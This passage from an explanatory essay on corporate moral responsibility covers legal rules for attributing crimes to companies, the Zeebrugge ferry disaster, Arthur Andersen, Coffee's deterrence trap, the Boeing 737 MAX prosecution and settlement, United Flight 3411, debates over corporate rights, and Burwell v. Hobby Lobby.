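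The article allows that a zombie with sufficiently sophisticated functions could be a proper target of praise and blame. Many real companies probably lack those functions, but the article recommends that we sometimes blame them anyway, as a bluff. The parents in Pettit's example do something similar when they hold a teenager responsible for his party in the hope of making him responsible. Public anger might, for example, push a company's managers to set up an office that reviews its past decisions. The company would then behave more like a real moral agent, though it would still count as a zombie on the article's account.

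Björnsson and Hess give much the same advice for companies that don't yet have procedures like Acme's, since public anger may lead them to adopt some. A company's managers may well know that philosophers doubt it can feel guilty, which would usually weaken a bluff, but they read the complaints and can feel guilty themselves.

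## Blame, punishment and rights for companies

Prosecutors charge companies with crimes, and a conviction condemns the company. In a civil suit, by contrast, a court can award damages without finding that anyone behaved badly, as when a scalded child's parents sue a water heater company over a defective valve. If companies can't deserve condemnation, convicting them seems only to increase what they pay. If they can deserve it, we may also have to ask whether they have rights.

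### Whose crime is the company's

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so courts need a rule about whose thoughts count as the company's.

American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it as part of her job and at least partly to benefit the company, a rule the Supreme Court accepted in 1909. The rule applies even if the employee is quite junior or the company told her not to do it. In the 1970s an appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction against Hilton because a purchasing agent at one hotel had threatened, against his managers' instructions, to stop buying from a supplier.

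This rule applies only if at least one employee is guilty. In a 1987 case, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved. The bank had also shown flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, so the case was not purely one of innocent ignorance. Suppose an engineer knows that a heater valve can scald, while a sales manager knows only that the company is still fitting it. Under the collective-knowledge idea, the company knows that it is selling dangerous heaters. Judges have mostly refused to go further and combine several innocent states of mind into an intention to deceive.

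English courts traditionally judged a company's guilt only by the people who represented its "directing mind and will", usually its directors and most senior officers. In 1971 the supermarket chain Tesco avoided conviction for overcharging a customer for washing powder. The store manager had failed to check the shelves, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because directors of large companies were further from the work.

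Parliament has since widened the test. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that from December 2023 a company could be guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that since 29 June 2026, section 250 of that Act has made an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of her authority. According to Mondaq, this adds to the old test without replacing it, and prosecutors needn't show that the organisation knew what she was doing. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence.

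A senior manager is, roughly, someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so a Tesco store manager might still not qualify. Section 250 also doesn't cover the case of the engineer and the sales manager, because neither has committed an offence that could be attributed to the company.

### The case for blaming the company

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains had asked for warning lights, but managers had dismissed the idea. An official inquiry found that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't show that anyone senior enough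 to be the company's directing mind was personally guilty.

Pettit uses this case to argue for holding companies themselves responsible. If the law blamed only individuals, people could organise a business so that it did harm without any of them being much at fault. Blaming the company assigns the responsibility that its members don't bear individually, and gives them a reason to change its procedures. In 2007, Parliament took a similar approach to deaths by creating an offence that depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities. A jury can now convict a company of manslaughter even if no individual is guilty of it.

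But the company would have much the same reason to fit warning lights if it had to compensate every victim regardless of fault, so Pettit's supporters need to say what blame adds. One answer is that blame distinguishes a fine from a price. Easterbrook and Fischel's manager, who breaks a rule whenever he would still profit after the penalty, treats the fine as a fee for permission. A conviction makes clear to him that he never had permission. This is a good reason to condemn companies in public, but it concerns the effects of condemnation, so it doesn't show that companies deserve it.

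### Who pays

The philosopher John Danley, an early critic of French, thought punishing companies was unfair to the people in them. According to the lecture notes in *Corporate Moral Agency*, he argued that a company has no body to lock up, so any punishment has to fall on human beings. If French is right that the company committed the crime and its members didn't, those members are "scapegoats".

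The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how badly punishing a company can hurt employees who had no part in its offence. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen, which had been losing clients since prosecutors charged it, stopped auditing public companies. Most of its 28,000 American staff had to find other work, though few of them had ever dealt with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

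Shareholders have a weaker complaint than staff, because a fine may do no more than take back the profits they made from the crime. But someone who bought her shares after the crime and before its discovery paid a price that already reflected those profits. Defenders of corporate punishment can reply that a burglar's children also suffer when he goes to prison. They do, but the court is punishing the burglar himself, whereas a fine on a company can take money only from people connected with it.

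Danley preferred to think of a company as a machine that a few people control for their own benefit, and to hold its designers and operators responsible. This would also address the opposite worry, that guilty individuals escape. Executives facing an investigation can offer the shareholders' money to end it, and a prosecutor may prefer a guaranteed settlement to a difficult trial. For example, prosecutors settled with General Motors over the ignition switch without charging anyone who worked there. Danley's proposal works less well for the ferry, where the company was badly designed but prosecutors couldn't convict the people who designed it.

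### When the right fine is too large

Coffee, whose article takes its title from the old saying about companies' souls and bodies, found a problem even for people who care only about deterrence. Suppose the water heater company can save $5 million by ignoring a safety rule, and has a 5% chance of getting caught. A board that cares only about money will obey if

chance of getting caught × fine > $5 million,

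so the fine has to exceed $100 million. If the whole company is worth $60 million, a larger fine can't take more than that, and the expected penalty is at most $3 million. The board will break the rule however large a fine the legislature sets. Coffee called this the deterrence trap.

With $60 million at stake, fines start to deter a company once its chance of getting caught is above 5 in 60, or about 8%. Hiring more inspectors might therefore work where heavier fines can't. The threat of prison might also deter managers, even though a company can't be jailed. Coffee also pointed out that a manager who expects to lose her job if she misses a target may take a risk that is bad for the company, so a fine on the company may not deter her at all.

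He proposed that courts fine companies in shares instead of cash. If the water heater company has a million shares, a court could make it issue another 250,000 to a fund for victims. The fund would own a fifth of the company, worth $12 million, and the company would keep the cash it needs to pay its staff. That would meet part of Danley's objection, but innocent shareholders would still lose, and the fine still couldn't take more than the company is worth.

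### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing employees misled the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to decide how much training pilots needed for the new model, about MCAS. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, agreed to suspend the case if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. According to the agreement, two of Boeing's pilots were responsible for the deception and senior managers had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, who argued that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's wider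 failures. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Flying magazine reported that one juror saw the affair more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because it would have let the company veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction.

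Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted a total penalty of $487.2 million, half of which it had already paid. It also promised $444.5 million for the victims' families (about $1.28 million for each person killed) and at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety. It agreed to hire a compliance consultant and to have its directors meet any families who wished to attend. Boeing admitted responsibility "under United States law for the acts of its officers, directors, employees, and agents". Under this American attribution rule, a company can admit responsibility without having had any intention of its own.

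Judge O'Connor had to decide whether to let the government drop its charge against Boeing. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with the objecting families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. The deal let Boeing choose its own consultant, although prosecutors had earlier insisted that the company couldn't reform without an independent monitor. He called the prosecutors' fear of losing at trial "unserious", since they had a confession signed by the chief executive. But he held that a judge can't block a dismissal merely because he disagrees with it, and he granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025.

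Some of the families appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In its decision, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges found that prosecutors had respected the families' right to consultation and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and the decision took effect on 18 June. Boeing therefore has no conviction, but the government can revive the charge if the company breaks the new agreement.

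All three worries about corporate punishment apply here, though not quite as originally imagined. Boeing recorded the second half of the penalty as an expense in 2024, so its shareholders that year bore the cost of a deception that began before the first crash, in 2018. Fortune (2025) reported that a conviction could have put Boeing's government contracts at risk, which would have hurt workers who had nothing to do with MCAS. The only person prosecutors tried was acquitted.

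Coffee's trap is about companies that can't pay, whereas Boeing's penalty was limited by what prosecutors took to be the legal maximum. That was twice the $243.6 million that Boeing was thought to have saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. If a company cares only about money, a fine of twice the gain deters it only when it has at least an even chance of getting caught. Some victims' families argued that the limit should be based on the victims' losses instead, and their lawyer had asked for $24.8 billion. But the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the fine was never its main financial reason to avoid a crash.

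After Boeing's plea deal failed, the families who then spoke to prosecutors wanted a trial, although some later supported the settlement. If companies can't deserve blame, it is hard to say what a trial would have given the families that a larger payment couldn't, apart from evidence about what particular people had done.

### Flight 3411

Anger at a company might be evidence that it is a moral agent. In April 2017 security officers dragged David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, off United Airlines Flight 3411 in Chicago because the airline wanted his seat for its crew. The next day people mentioned United on Twitter 1.2 million times, and activity on its Facebook page rose from the usual 700 interactions a day to 135,000. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm are most struck by the outrage United provoked by trying to blame Dao. People seemed to expect a proper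 answer from the company and got angrier when they didn't get one.

Morrison and colleagues build their account of moral agency on such exchanges. They don't think anger is enough, since people also get angry with hurricanes. A company must satisfy three conditions:

- **Attitude:** outsiders can form attitudes such as resentment towards the company, and not just towards people in it.
- **Address:** expressing those attitudes can start a dialogue with the company.
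- **Authority:** the company can accept that other people are entitled to make moral demands of it, weigh those demands and respond properly.

The second condition requires a place to complain that is open to everyone the company affects, so shareholder meetings are not enough. Someone must also pass the complaints to the people who make decisions. If United employed staff to read Twitter but ignored their reports, its critics there would not be talking to the company.

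The third condition is the hardest to meet. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, whose schools do a lot of good. When it learns that a staff member has abused pupils, it covers up the crime to protect its funding. ImpactCo has aims and can reason about them, but it considers the children's complaint only as a threat to its work. United was facing a boycott when it apologised to Dao and changed its rules on removing passengers, so it might have been reasoning the same way. Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any real company meets all three conditions.

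The anger at United is also weak evidence because the public seems to have chosen its target largely by the name on the plane. The officers worked for the city of Chicago, and a smaller airline was operating the flight under United's brand. United did bear some responsibility, since its staff had asked for the seats and its chief executive at first defended what happened.

Morrison and colleagues also don't think that courts have to settle whether a company is an agent before punishing it. People scold a dog to change its behaviour without supposing that it understands moral reasons, and a court can fine a company for the same purpose. A company then couldn't escape a fine by arguing that it has no conscience. But if punishment is only training, its results have to justify the harm it does to innocent shareholders and staff, which makes Danley's and Coffee's objections more pressing.

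### Whether companies have rights of their own

Some critics of corporate moral agency argue that if a company can owe us moral consideration, we may owe it some in return. It would then be a moral patient, meaning something whose own interests count morally, and closing it down might wrong the company as well as its staff. These critics find that conclusion absurd and think anyone who believes in corporate moral agency must accept it.

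Most defenders of corporate agency reply that a company could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, just as a newborn baby is a moral patient without being a moral agent. Hess, for example, thinks that people have rights because they are vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation, which companies don't have.

The philosopher Kenneth Silver objects that this assumes one disputed view of what makes something matter morally. He considers five possible grounds: having ends of one's own, reasoning, caring, feeling pleasure or pain, and having conscious experience. He argues that people who believe in corporate agency should accept that companies meet all five.

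Having a good of its own and being able to reason are fairly straightforward grounds for giving a company moral standing. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants. A larger market share can be good for a company even if all its present shareholders and staff will have left before it pays off, so the company's good isn't simply theirs. Kant based moral worth on the ability to reason about what to do, and List and Pettit say companies have this ability. Feeling and experience are harder to attribute to companies, but Silver argues that if the right organisation is enough for a company to have beliefs, it may be enough for experience too. We can't rule this out, and he thinks too much is at stake to assume it is false.

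Silver accepts that companies may have few rights, and that these may differ from ours. This makes his conclusion easier to accept but less important. Taylor's view covers microbes, and if a company's interests count for as much as a microbe's, a court does it little wrong by dissolving it. Suppose the water heater company closes after paying its creditors, finding its staff equally good jobs and compensating its shareholders in full. If the company mattered for its own sake, there would still be something to regret on its behalf, but most people would probably struggle to say what.

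In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins argues that companies have a limited range of fundamental rights, meaning rights that don't depend on anyone else's rights or interests. A company's right to buy property isn't fundamental if we grant it only because it is useful to people. Collins accepts that only beings with feelings have fundamental rights, but she argues that blame also requires something like feeling. A complex machine can judge what should be done and act on that judgment, so it can meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, yet she thinks it would be a mistake to blame it. If companies can deserve blame, they must have something the machine lacks, and Collins thinks they acquire it from their members. In that case, companies can't be denied fundamental rights on the grounds that they lack feelings. She adds that the existence of these rights depends on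 what human beings think and do.

Semler has argued that an agent without feelings can still be responsible, and so would reject the premise about machines. The idea of acquired feelings also risks double counting. If dissolving a company hurts its staff, they already have a claim against whoever dissolved it, and it isn't clear why the company should have another claim based on the same pain.

### Hobby Lobby's religion

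The law can protect a company's claim of conscience without settling any of this. Under President Obama's health care reforms, large employers had to provide insurance that covered twenty kinds of contraception. The Green family, who owned the craft chain Hobby Lobby, objected to four because they believed these could destroy an embryo. If the company had left the four out, it could have owed about $475 million a year.

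The Greens relied on a 1993 statute that limits the government's power to burden "a person's exercise of religion". In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Under another federal statute, the word "person" normally includes corporations, and Justice Samuel Alito saw no reason to depart from that definition here. He wrote that the point of treating companies as persons is to protect human beings, and that giving Hobby Lobby religious freedom "protects the religious liberty of the humans who own and control those companies". In Collins's terms, the right he recognised was not fundamental, so he didn't need to decide whether a company can believe anything.

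Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, quoted an earlier opinion that corporations "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings". She also pointed out that the Greens had set up a legally separate company, so they weren't liable for its debts, but they wanted it to share their religion at the expense of thousands of employees who might not share it. Two of the other dissenters declined to say whether a business company could bring such a claim at all.

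Alito limited the ruling to closely held companies, meaning those with few owners. He doubted that large listed companies would often make similar claims, because their shareholders would have to agree on a religion. If such a company did object, a judge would have no family's beliefs to protect and would find it much harder to avoid asking whether the company itself had beliefs.
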